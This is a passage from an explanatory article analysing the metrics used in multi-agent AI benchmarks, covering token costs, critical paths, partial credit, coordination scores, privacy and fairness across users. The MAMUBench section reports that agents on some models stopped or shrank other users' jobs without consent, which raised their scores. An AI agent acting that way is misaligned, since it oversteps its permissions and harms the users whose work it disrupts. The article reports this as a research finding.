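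The saving depends on the task. In a BrowseComp test mentioned on the K2.6 help page, critical steps fell by about 40%, or a factor of 1.7, while accuracy rose from 15.9% to 33.3%. Those scores are so far below the published ones that they must come from a different model or setup. Still, a smaller saving is plausible on BrowseComp, because an agent often has to solve one clue before it can begin the next search.

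### Busy subagents don't always save time

Someone might try to measure parallel work by counting how many subagents run at once. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, compared this count with the time saved. Their parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at the same time. Their parallelism gain is

parallelism gain = time if everything ran in series ÷ actual time

Among ten lead agents, Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the lead agent organizes the work, since subagents that wait for one another or repeat each other's work add to the count without helping the user.

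Useless work raises the gain if the time in series includes everything the subagents did. The team in the example has a gain of 64 ÷ 10 = 6.4, and the ten pointless subagents would raise it to 12.4. Moonshot's comparison avoids this problem because it measures how long a single agent takes to reach the same score.

A lead agent trained for one swarm may also do poorly with another. In SwarmBench, the lead agent can't use tools itself and has to choose its subagents from a pool of other models. On the benchmark's version of WideSearch, K2.5 scored 12.05, the second lowest of the ten models, while GPT-5.4 scored 38.67.

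In SwarmBench, which has eight tasks, scores generally rose with cost in mathematics and batch downloading. On five other tasks, including wide search and the analysis of system failures, some of the cheaper runs did nearly as well as the best ones. Runs led by a small Qwen model often cost more than runs led by a much larger one and still got worse results, so choosing a cheaper lead agent can raise the total cost.

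### Where the tokens go

Much of a team's bill pays for reading the same text again. *Token Coherence* (2026) gives the example of five agents that each receive a shared text of 8,192 tokens at every one of 50 steps:

5 × 50 × 8,192 = 2,048,000 tokens

If each agent could read the text once and remember it, they would need only 40,960 tokens. In practice, a language model processes its whole context at every call, so text that stays in the context adds to the token count each time, even if nobody sends it again. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which makes the bill smaller than the token count suggests.

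The number of tokens read grows quickly when every agent reads everything the team writes. If five agents write 1,000 tokens each and all five read the result, they read 25,000 tokens in total. Ten agents would read 100,000, so doubling the team quadruples the reading. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that teams of five agents reviewing code used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run, and that 29% to 38% of this was context that agents read but did not act on. *Token Coherence* cites duplication rates of 72% when agents work in a line and 86% when they are all on the same level. Duplicated text is not necessarily unused, since an agent may need a passage that another agent has also read.

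Instructions and message histories also reduce what is left for thinking when the budget is fixed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi writes the budget for each call as

tokens per call = (total budget − tokens for instructions and histories) ÷ (agents × rounds)

With a budget of 20,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of overhead per agent, a single agent has 19,000 left for reasoning in one call. Five agents that communicate for three rounds have 15,000 left for 15 calls, or 1,000 per call.

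Shorter messages use fewer tokens, but they can leave out what the next agent needs. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compares several ways of passing on work. Forwarding an agent's full output uses many tokens and is repetitive. Sending only its conclusion loses too much if the receiver doesn't know the background, and sending only the finished work leaves the receiver to guess what to do with it. The paper's own format cut the tokens used per solved task by 47% in SWE-agent, a system for fixing software.

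Neither a coverage score nor the critical path shows duplicated work. If two of the ten subagents in the example search for the same facts, 6 of the 64 steps are redundant, but the critical path is still 10 steps.

Dividing the work can also save tokens, however. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's history, and the agent rereads its whole history at the next step. A single agent that takes all 60 search steps reads

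1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 59) = 1,770,000 tokens

If each of ten subagents takes 6 steps, it reads 15,000 tokens, and the team reads 150,000. Even with the instructions and final reports added, the team reads far less than the single agent, assuming that the parts are independent and that the single agent never discards anything. The number of steps alone therefore can't determine which option uses fewer tokens.

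### Is eight the best size for a team?

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the most efficient number of agents. The title refers to a book by Frederick Brooks on why adding people to a software project can slow it down. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as a library system and a ticket-booking site, and measured

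tokens per agent = total tokens ÷ number of agents

Tokens per agent fall as a team grows to about eight agents (six for the ticket-booking site), then rise as the agents use more tokens to coordinate.

Tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency for anyone who pays for the tokens. Total tokens rose with the number of agents in every case, so a single agent was always the cheapest. Suppose one agent builds an application with 10,000 tokens, and eight agents build the same application with 40,000. Tokens per agent fall from 10,000 to 5,000, but the bill quadruples. Adding an agent that does almost nothing would also improve the figure.

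Average token use per agent is lowest at eight agents and rises with a ninth, so the ninth would add more tokens than the first eight used on average. This is a sign of growing overhead, but it isn't a reason to use eight agents, because the curves don't show whether larger teams built better applications or finished sooner. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out quality and running time.

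They measured both when they tested their own design, which has a coordinator and specialists with limited contact. It made fewer calls to the model than MetaGPT, an older system that imitates the roles in a software company, but used more of everything else.

| | MetaGPT | Wu and colleagues' design |
|---|---|---|
| Required functions that worked | 51% | 84% |
| Calls to the model | 15 | 10 |
| Total tokens | 1,896 | 7,637 |
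| Running time | about 25 s | 136 s |

Dividing tokens by the share of functions that worked gives about 3,700 for MetaGPT and 9,100 for the new design. MetaGPT is more efficient by that ratio, although half of what the client asked for doesn't work.

The comparison with Claude Code was closer. The new design completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%, and they used nearly the same number of tokens. But the new design took 215 seconds on average, compared with 160 for Claude Code. One of the five applications accounts for almost nine-tenths of that difference.

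### How the arrangement affects cost, time and reliability

The number of agents may matter less than how they work together. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three arrangements on the same questions with six models. CRAG looks up documents, checks whether they are relevant and answers. Plan-and-Execute writes a plan, carries out a step and revises the plan. LATS explores a tree of possible approaches.

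| Arrangement | Agents | Median cost per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 5 | $0.0010 | 42.8 s |
| LATS | 3 | $0.0101 | 32.3 s |
| Plan-and-Execute | 3 | $0.0126 | 101.5 s |

CRAG, the largest team, was by far the cheapest. LATS was about ten seconds faster but cost ten times as much, so both are on the Pareto frontier for cost and time. Plan-and-Execute was slower and more expensive than either, and its average accuracy was 48.3%, compared with CRAG's 70.6%. CRAG was designed for questions that require looking things up, so it may lose this advantage on other tasks.

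Plan-and-Execute's times were also unpredictable, and the middle half of its runs took anywhere from 31 seconds to almost six minutes.

When Ma and colleagues gave Plan-and-Execute a web search tool, its median time rose by 34 seconds but its cost fell slightly. With real information to work from, the planner wrote plans of a few hundred tokens instead of more than 1,500. Web search made CRAG slower and more expensive, but raised its median accuracy by 35.7%, while Plan-and-Execute's fell slightly.

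Smaller models didn't reliably save money. GPT-5 nano cost $0.043 per task on average, while the larger GPT-5 mini cost $0.033. Ma and colleagues found that more capable models often need fewer attempts, which can offset a higher price per token.

The same team can also take a different route each time. Ma and colleagues ran 12 systems at least 20 times each and compared the runs on two measures. The first, the share of links between agents that two runs have in common, averaged 0.86. The second also accounts for order and averaged 0.65. For example, a run that makes calls A, B, C and D and one that makes A, C, B and D score 1 on the first measure but 0.75 on the second, because only three of the four calls can be matched in the same order. A travel-planning team whose members always spoke in a fixed order scored 1 on both.

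A different order can change the cost or the time, which is a reason to distrust comparisons based on one run per system, such as the one in *SoL-Pi*. Some runs never finish. In several Plan-and-Execute runs, one agent found the right answer, but another kept rejecting it until time ran out, so the team never submitted it.

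## How do benchmark suites record several measures at once?

When only success rate is measured, a team that found the right answer but never submitted it, as in some of Ma and colleagues' runs, scores the same as one that found nothing. Benchmark designers therefore also record measures such as partial progress, the quality of the teamwork, the resources that messages use and how evenly the benefits fall on the people the agents serve. Each of these needs a formula, and the choice of formula can change a ranking as much as the choice of measure.

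### Partial credit

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MultiAgentBench*, divide each task into milestones. Their suite has six scenarios, including coding, building in Minecraft and bargaining. A language model follows each run and notes when the team reaches a milestone and which agents contributed to it. If there are N agents and M milestones, and agent j contributed to nⱼ of them, then

milestone score = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) ÷ (N × M)

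This formula penalizes agents for dividing the work. Suppose a task has 10 milestones and all of them are reached. A single agent scores 1. A team of five agents that each take two milestones scores 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2, and it could score 1 only if all five contributed to every milestone.

When teams of one to seven agents wrote research proposals, the milestone score fell as the team grew. Zhu and colleagues link the fall to the growing difficulty of collaboration, but the milestone formula would give larger teams lower scores even if the agents collaborated perfectly. The score for the finished proposals rose slightly when the team grew from one agent to three.

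*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) records partial correctness as well as success, to locate failures. The suite has 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list or sorting the list. Each task splits its data equally among 2 to 100 agents. The team succeeds only if every agent submits the right answer. On the simplest group of tasks, partial correctness is the share of agents whose answer is right or close enough.

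With DeepSeek-V3.1, partial correctness on those tasks averaged 88.0%, but only 62.0% of runs succeeded. Liu and colleagues interpret the 26-point gap as failed integration, meaning that the agents had collected nearly all the information but could not combine it into a correct answer.

Requiring every agent to be right could produce a gap like the one in WideSearch, where the strict success rate is far below the item F1. If each of ten agents had an independent 88% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 28% of the time. A run also fails if communication breaks down and even one agent never receives the correct answer that a teammate worked out.

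The suite's comparison with a single agent that holds all the data is better evidence. With GPT-OSS-120B, teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate, depending on the kind of task. Teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% of that rate on the two harder kinds. The problems were the same, so the losses came from dividing the data among agents.

Partial credit is most useful when systems complete few tasks in full. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 business operations and software engineering tasks whose parts depend on one another. A program checks the final files and records, then reports a progress score and a resolved rate, which is the share of tasks completed in full. No system completed more than 3 of the 48 tasks.

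| System | Progress, GPT-6 Luna | Tasks completed | Progress, DeepSeek-Flash | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17.7 | 2 | 21.9 | 3 |
| Meta-Team | 22.6 | 3 | 23.9 | 2 |
| Superagent | 9.7 | 1 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Magentic-One | 6.5 | 0 | 7.6 | 0 |
| AOrchestra | 5.4 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

With DeepSeek-Flash, the Meta-Team system made more progress than the single agent but completed one fewer task, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion. However, three of the four multi-agent systems scored far lower on progress than the single agent.

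### Judging the teamwork

MultiAgentBench records a coordination score as well as milestones. A language model rates the team's communication and its planning on a five-point scale, and the score is the average of the two ratings, multiplied by 20. In the coding scenario, the five tested models rank in the opposite order on coordination score and task score.

| Model | Task score | Coordination score |
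|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65.10 | 66.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.10 | 67.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.90 | 67.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.60 | 74.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.50 | 76.20 |

Llama 3.1 70B had the best coordination score (75.00) and the worst task score (0.21) in Minecraft, but the best task score and the worst coordination score in the database scenario.

Zhu and colleagues still call coordination a good indicator of task performance, saying that one model came first on both scores in three scenarios. Their results show this in only two, bargaining and the game Werewolf. A team can evidently write sensible plans and polite messages without being able to do the task.

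Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, replace the overall rating with many small questions. Teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills carry out tasks in an online role-playing game. If a team succeeds, a language model starts from the action that achieved the goal and works backward, round by round, marking each earlier action that made a marked action possible. The measure is

causal collaboration effectiveness = marked actions ÷ all actions

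In one run, a lumberjack gave logs to a woodworker and a wizard, who needed them for crafting. Of the team's 27 actions, 12 contributed to the result, for a score of 0.44.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 52.0% of the tasks and had an average effectiveness of 0.320. Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of its agents' actions helped. But they set effectiveness to zero for every failed task, however useful the actions were. Dividing the average by the success rate gives an average of about 0.62 for solved tasks alone.

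| Model | Tasks solved | Effectiveness, all tasks | Effectiveness, solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.63 |

When Gemini's agents succeeded, about 62% of their actions helped. On solved tasks the four models are close, and Gemini is no longer first, although each model solved a different set of tasks. The large differences in the published averages therefore come mostly from how many tasks each model solved, which the success rate already measures.

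The share of helpful actions also doesn't show who performed them. If ten agents take ten actions each and 20 of the 100 help, the score is 0.2 whether each agent performed two of the helpful actions or two agents performed all 20.

### Counting the cost of messages

Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, avoid judges altogether. Their agents each see part of what the team needs, and programs score the results of three kinds of task: answering questions, scheduling a meeting and gathering resources on a map. The suite's measure of efficiency is

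communication efficiency = task score ÷ thousands of message tokens

On the simpler scheduling tasks, one DeepSeek-V3.2 team kept a record of rejected times, and a second team did the same and also followed a fixed procedure for proposing and voting. The first team succeeded 45% of the time using 507 message tokens, for an efficiency of 88.8. The second succeeded 74% of the time but used 840 tokens, so its efficiency was slightly lower, at 88.1.

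The ratio is even less useful for teams that hardly communicate. In the resource game, silent GPT-5-nano agents with a memory scored 46.7. The best communicating team scored 58.2 using 1,851 message tokens, for an efficiency of 31.4 per 1,000 tokens. The silent team has no efficiency figure because its score would be divided by zero. If it had sent one pointless 10-token message and scored the same, its efficiency would have been about 4,670.

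Dividing the extra points by the extra tokens makes more sense. Communication raised the score by 11.5 points, or 6.2 points per thousand extra tokens. Most of the published figure of 31.4 comes from points that the agents could earn without communicating.

Chu and colleagues also leave private reasoning out of the token count. If an agent spends 20,000 tokens guessing what its teammates will do and then sends a 50-token message, only those 50 count. This is reasonable for measuring traffic between agents, but someone who pays for all the tokens could choose the wrong team by relying on this count.

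Silo-Bench has two other measures of communication, and factors besides how efficiently the agents communicate affect both. Communication density is the number of messages divided by N(N − 1), the number of ordered pairs of agents. If every other agent sends its result to one collector, which sends each of them the answer, the team uses 2(N − 1) messages. The density is then 2/N, or 0.2 for ten agents and 0.02 for a hundred. Liu and colleagues found that density fell in larger teams and describe this as agents communicating less when they most need to. But on tasks that need only a collector, an efficient team's density would also fall as it grew.

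The suite's token measure divides the total tokens the agents write by the number of rounds. A team that writes 60,000 tokens in 5 rounds gets 12,000, while one that writes 120,000 in 20 rounds gets 6,000. The second team looks twice as efficient, although its agents wrote twice as many tokens.

In MAC-Bench, Chen and colleagues cap token use at 5, 10 or 15 million tokens per task instead of scoring it. As with the time limit in the League of Robot Runners, a system earns no credit for staying well below the cap. Agents in a team often read the same text several times, so a team may reach the cap when a single agent that has made the same progress could continue.

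A suite can also report resource use separately from the score. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran four of MultiAgentBench's scenarios with common software and recorded steps, tokens and time. On the research tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.7 and GPT-5 mini 88.0, but Gemini used 2.3 million input tokens and 52 minutes per task, while GPT-5 mini used 0.45 million and 5 minutes.

The rerun also changed the scores. In coding, GPT-4o mini fell from 65.1 to 46.3 and Llama 3.1 70B from 62.1 to 52.1, which reversed their order, so the original ranking depended partly on the software around the models.

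### Five measures of a meeting

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) records five measures of agents that schedule meetings. Five agents each manage one person's calendar of 16 time slots, which no other agent can see. Five meetings arrive one after another, each for three of the five people. Many slots already hold errands. Some errands can't be moved, and moving any of the others incurs a penalty.

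For comparison, a solver that sees every calendar finds the cheapest possible schedule. The measures for each agent are:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Success | Meetings scheduled ÷ meetings the agent should attend |
| Excess cost | The agent's cost minus its cost in the solver's schedule, or zero if that is negative |
| Privacy loss | How far other agents' beliefs about each slot move from 50%, added up over the slots |
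| Communication | Messages sent ÷ meetings scheduled |
| Unfairness | The distance between the agent's excess cost and the group's average |

Zou and colleagues measure both scheduling success and privacy leakage. A meeting counts as scheduled only if all three participants put it in the same slot and participants' calendars still agree on all earlier meetings. The leakage score rises by 0.4 when an observer correctly goes from 50% to 90% sure that a slot is busy or free. The researchers estimate these beliefs by asking the agents after each round. They treat the estimate as a lower limit because a separate judge that read the messages found more leakage.

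The next table shows four of the seven models they tested, in games where errands had different costs. Lower is better in every column except success.

| Model | Success | Excess cost | Privacy loss | Messages per meeting | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 15.27 | 3.24 | 0.964 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 12.85 | 3.50 | 0.913 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 3.49 | 3.20 | 0.627 |
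| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 4.60 | 3.44 | 1.376 |

DeepSeek scheduled the largest share of its meetings but leaked the most information. Llama was the best of the seven models on the other four measures but scheduled the second-smallest share of its meetings, after GPT-5.4 Mini. Because the games mixed models, each figure depends partly on the model's teammates.

GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little private information, but it had the highest excess cost and was the least fair. Zou and colleagues found that it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models. Without that information, teammates can't tell who would suffer most from a change. Llama leaked even less private information and was the fairest, so privacy doesn't always lead to unfairness.

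The conflict between privacy and success is clearer in fixed procedures that don't use language models. One procedure, in which agents send the organizer their cost for every slot, scheduled all the meetings with an excess cost of 0.32 and two messages per meeting. Another leaked nothing but scheduled only 48.9% of the meetings. The best language model scheduled 84.4%, well short of what is possible when agents share all their costs.

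### Why a missed meeting looks cheap

Agents don't have to move errands for a meeting they fail to schedule. To keep the comparison fair, the solver's cost also covers only the meetings the agents scheduled. A missed meeting therefore adds no excess cost.

Zou and colleagues correct for this with a second schedule. The solver finds the most expensive way to fit in all the meetings, and the gap between an agent's costs in the worst and best complete schedules becomes the penalty for each meeting it misses:

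adjusted cost = (excess cost + missed meetings × penalty) ÷ meetings the agent should attend

If an agent has three meetings that would cost it 3 in the best complete schedule and 9 in the worst, the penalty is 6.

| What the agent does | Excess cost | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules all three at a cost of 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Schedules all three in the worst way | 6 | 2 |
| Schedules one at the lowest cost and misses two | 0 | 4 |

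The agent that misses two meetings has the best excess cost but the worst adjusted cost, because the penalty for missing meetings is deliberately severe. Missing one adds 2 to the adjusted cost, as much as scheduling all three meetings in the worst way.

The correction can still fail for an individual agent. The worst schedule is the one with the highest total cost for the group, so a particular agent's cost may be no higher in it than in the best schedule, and that agent can then miss meetings without a penalty. Zou and colleagues also use the adjusted cost only when they plot cost against privacy, so the excess costs in their main results, including Llama's low 0.24, don't include a penalty for missed meetings.

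Another difficulty is that the cost scale shown to agents differs from the one used for scoring. In early tests, models treated costs of 1, 2 and 3 as nearly the same, so the agents now see 1, 10 and 100, while the scoring still uses the original values. Suppose a meeting could go in either of two slots. The first would require one person to move a high-cost errand, and the second would require two people to each move a medium-cost one. The agents see costs of 100 and 20 and should choose the second slot. The scoring gives 3 and 4, so the agents receive an excess cost for making the right choice on the information they had.

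### When every user has a separate agent

CalBench's agents represent different people, but everyone wants the meetings to take place. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied users whose requests compete for something scarce. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with a team of agents, one per user, that can exchange messages. The study has 77 scenarios in four environments, and 74 of them, from three of the environments, make up the benchmark MAMUBench.

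The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. The table gives the results for three of them with Claude Opus 5.

| Environment | What counts | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a token budget | Value of the finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a queue for releasing code | Value of the released changes, relative to the best possible | 92% | 81% |
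| Patients share a clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth environment, users share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. The score measures whether the result meets one user's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met that request about twice as often as the teams did.

The coordinator sees every request and has no single user to favor. The clinic results help separate these two advantages. When each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's team succeeded in 92.8% of cases and its coordinator in 96.8%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the team fell to 56.9% and the coordinator only to 92.6%, so most of that model's loss came from scattered information. Opus 5's team trailed its coordinator by about 12 points even when the facts arrived together,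 often because its agents booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could share patient notes but not send messages succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for agents that could do both. But in the token-budget environment, which had no shared notes, teams that couldn't send messages reached only 7% of the best possible value.

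Small changes to the system recovered much of the loss. In the shared orders and bookings, an agent could check out before it had read a teammate's message. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs without changes, 45.5% of them honored the request. That rose to 73.1% when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. In the clinic, three added instructions raised Opus 5's team to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that the coordinator reached without them. The poor results therefore apply to teams with ordinary instructions and tools, and don't show that separate agents must do worse.

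MAMUBench doesn't score efficiency, although one pass through its 74 scenarios with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens. That is an average of 46 million per scenario, three times MAC-Bench's highest cap.

### The total or the worst-off user?

In the token-budget environment, the score is the total value of the finished jobs, so an agent can raise it by stopping another user's less valuable job. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5's never did. Runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who looked only at the score would prefer the agents that interfered.

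Paliskara and colleagues also report how evenly the results were spread, using the Jain index:

Jain index = (sum of users' results)² ÷ (number of users × sum of squared results)

A fairness score measures how evenly a model spreads results across users. It is 1 when all users do equally well and, with four users, 0.25 when only one of them gets anything. By this score, Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models.

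Evenness is not the same as helping the worst-off user. Suppose four users share a budget, and three plans give them these values:

| Plan | Results for the four users | Total | Worst-off user | Jain index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 4, 0 | 28 | 0 | 0.64 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Plan A has the highest total but gives one user nothing. The Jain index is the same for plans B and C, although everyone is better off under B. CalBench's unfairness measure has the same weakness. If all five people have an excess cost of 4, unfairness is zero, but if one person has an excess cost of 1 and the rest have none, it averages 0.32.

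Scoring by the worst-off user selects plan B. It can also give that user too much weight, because it ranks results of 7, 7, 7 and 7 above results of 6, 20, 20 and 20.

The outer aggregator, when applied to users instead of tasks, can be either a sum or a minimum. If the researchers all work for one laboratory, its director may reasonably care most about the total. A patient who misses an urgent appointment gains nothing from other patients' appointments, so a clinic needs a measure that stays low when any patient is badly served, even if the average is good. The clinic environment already takes a minimum over two people, since a case succeeds only if both the urgent patient and the displaced patient get an appointment.

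The score for shared orders and bookings depends on one user's request, so an order could meet that request, disappoint everyone else and still count as a success. For users with separate agents, reporting the total across users and the worst-off user's result would be more informative than reporting either one with an index of how evenly results are spread.

### What makes a suite a test of coordination?

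A suite can record many measures without testing whether agents coordinate. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, audited existing benchmarks on four dimensions:

- task success
- parallel efficiency, such as the time saved and the share of subagents doing useful work
- collaboration quality, such as how often messages repeat one another and whether a debate reaches a resolution
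- overhead, such as the tokens used for each handover and how far one error spreads

Zhang proposes that a benchmark should count as designed for multi-agent systems only if it reports at least three of the four measures. The main argument for this rule is that success alone doesn't show whether a system coordinated better or used more computation. Most of the benchmarks in the audit reported only success. No open benchmark covered all four measures, and MultiAgentBench covered success and parts of the next two.

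The audit ended in early May 2026, before most of the suites described here appeared, and the rule is hard to apply to some of them. AgentWorld's share of helpful actions could count as collaboration quality. It also closely matches one of Zhang's measures of parallel efficiency, the share of subagents' actions that are relevant to the task. AgentWorld could therefore cover two dimensions or three, depending on whether one number may count twice. CalBench records five measures, but excess cost, privacy and fairness to users do not clearly fit any of the four dimensions.

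The rule also covers only what a benchmark reports, but a test of coordination needs suitable tasks as well as several measures. Chen and colleagues examined 50 tasks from each of three popular benchmarks. In GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, 98% were a single piece of work or mainly a sequence of steps, as were 74% in Terminal-Bench 2.0. GAIA would satisfy the rule if it added a timer, a token counter and a check for repeated messages, even though its tasks hardly need a team. MAC-Bench's tasks do need a team, or at least contain separate parts that depend on one another, but its two main scores both measure success.

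### What judged scores and ratios hide

A rating of four out of five doesn't show what the judge would have required for a five. Shu and colleagues object that such ratings are subjective and can change when a different model is the judge. Their method still uses a language model, but a person can check its individual answers against the record, such as whether catching shrimp made a later delivery of shrimp possible.

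A language model used as a judge may also give higher scores to outputs like its own. In the UniACE rerun, Gemini 3 Flash was both the judge and one of the four newer models being compared. It came first in research and bargaining, the two scenarios where MultiAgentBench uses a language model as the judge. GPT-5 mini beat it in coding and database work, where the scoring follows fixed rules. Gemini may be better at research and bargaining, but finding out would require a different judge.

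Paliskara and colleagues limit this problem by calculating every outcome from the environment's records. They use Claude models only to label behavior, such as whether an agent had consent to stop a job, and do not check those labels against human judgments. The figures for interference are therefore less certain than those for finished jobs.

Ratios are easier to reproduce but don't show the amounts used to calculate them. One of Zhang's proposed measures divides the tokens used for coordination by all the tokens the team used. If a team uses 2,000 of its 10,000 tokens to coordinate, its overhead is 20%. If its agents then add 10,000 tokens of useless reasoning, the overhead falls to 10%, although the team still uses 2,000 tokens to coordinate and its total has doubled.

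Zhang recommends publishing the full record of each run, with its messages, tool calls, tokens and times, so that other researchers can calculate different measures from it. Even publishing both parts of a ratio helps. For example, calculating the figure of 6.2 extra points per thousand message tokens in MASBench's resource game requires the number of tokens and the score of the team that sent no messages, as well as the published efficiency of 31.4.

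## How can score, price and time be combined into one choice?

A full record of each run lets people calculate any measure, but a developer choosing one setup still needs a rule for combining score, price and time. Different rules can lead to different choices from the same table, as the figures in Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) show.

### Eight ways to build a web application

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked both alone and as a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort, for a total of eight setups. In a team, a lead agent could hand parts of the work to up to five subagents at once.

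The tasks came from the company's own benchmark. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) describes it as a test of building a complete application, unlike benchmarks that ask for changes to existing code. Agents test each finished application by clicking through it in a web browser. The score is the share of tests that an application passes, averaged over all 50 applications, so it gives partial credit.

| Setup | Score | Average cost per application | Median time |
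|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium effort, single agent | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min |
| Sol, medium effort, team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| Sol, max effort, single agent | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min |
| Sol, max effort, team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Opus, medium effort, single agent | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min |
| Opus, medium effort, team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Opus, max effort, single agent | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min |
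| Opus, max effort, team | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents with the same model and effort. Of the four differences in score, only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005). The others ranged from −0.3 to +3.4 points.

Most of the extra cost came from subagents rereading the specification and their own work. In the median application at max effort, Opus's subagents read 224 million cached tokens (text the provider had recently processed), compared with 55 million for the single agent.

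Sol's lead agent divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes, and Sol's teams finished sooner than its single agents. Opus's lead agent usually wrote a plan for how the parts would fit together, then started builders and testers in successive waves. Each wave had to wait for the one before, so the critical path stayed long, and at max effort the team took 2.3 times as long as the single agent.

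A developer can also raise the effort instead of adding subagents. For Sol, this gave a score of 89.0% rather than 84.9%, but cost 1.6 times as much and took about three times as long.

### Four rules, four picks

| Rule | Pick |
|---|---|
| Highest score | Opus, max effort, team (93.2%) |
| Highest score per dollar | Sol, medium effort, single agent (63.6 points per dollar) |
| Lowest cost with a score above 90% | Opus, medium effort, single agent ($4.08) |
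| Highest score with a median time under 15 minutes | Sol, medium effort, team (84.9%) |

Two of the picks are teams and two are single agents, so whether a team is worth having depends on the rule.

These four setups also form the Pareto frontier, and none of them beats another on score, cost and time together. Of the four, the Opus team has the highest score, Sol's single agent has the lowest cost and Sol's team has the shortest time. Opus's medium-effort single agent scores higher than both of these Sol setups and is cheaper and faster than the Opus team. It also beats each of the four setups off the frontier on all three measures. Sol's max-effort team, for example, scored 1.1 points lower, cost twice as much and took 7 minutes longer.

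The frontier stays the same if time is ignored, but without cost, Sol's single agent is no longer on it, because Sol's medium-effort team scored higher and was half a minute faster.

### How much of the frontier is luck?

Each setup built each application only once, so its score is partly luck. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 12.4 points for the one significant gain, and from −1.4 to +8.3 points for the gain from using a team with Opus at max effort.

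Some picks depend more on luck than others. Opus's $122 max-effort team is on the frontier only because it scored 1.7 points higher than Opus's medium-effort single agent, which cost one-thirtieth as much. Vals AI doesn't report a test of that pair, but the larger 3.4-point gap between the two max-effort Opus setups was not significant. If the single agent is really as good as the team, the team is off the frontier. Conversely, Opus's medium-effort team missed the frontier by 0.3 points.

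The pick under the 90% rule is also uncertain, since Opus's medium-effort single agent exceeded the threshold by only 1.5 points. The pick under the 15-minute rule is safer because only two setups were fast enough, and the difference between them is the significant one.

Other frontiers are just as uncertain. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) compared each system on the frontier with the next more expensive one, across seven benchmarks. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. On 48 software repair tasks, the most accurate run cost $170.78, and they could not show that it was better than a run that cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower.

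Small benchmarks make this almost unavoidable. When tasks are pass or fail, two systems differ only on tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. If there are m such tasks and all of them favor the same system, the chance of a result that one-sided between equally good systems is

p = 2 × (1/2)^m

If two systems differ on five tasks and all five favor the same system, p = 0.063. With six such tasks, p = 0.031, so a significant result at the usual 5% level needs at least six. On a 48-task benchmark, six tasks make a gap of 12.5 points, and the gap must be larger if some tasks favor the other system. On the one benchmark with 307 tasks, all four steps were significant. Vals AI could detect a gap of 7.3 points with 50 applications partly because its score gives partial credit.

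A difference that isn't significant may still be large. On the software repair tasks, Srinivasan and Menzies could rule out a gap of more than 10 points for only 4.8% of the pairs of runs.

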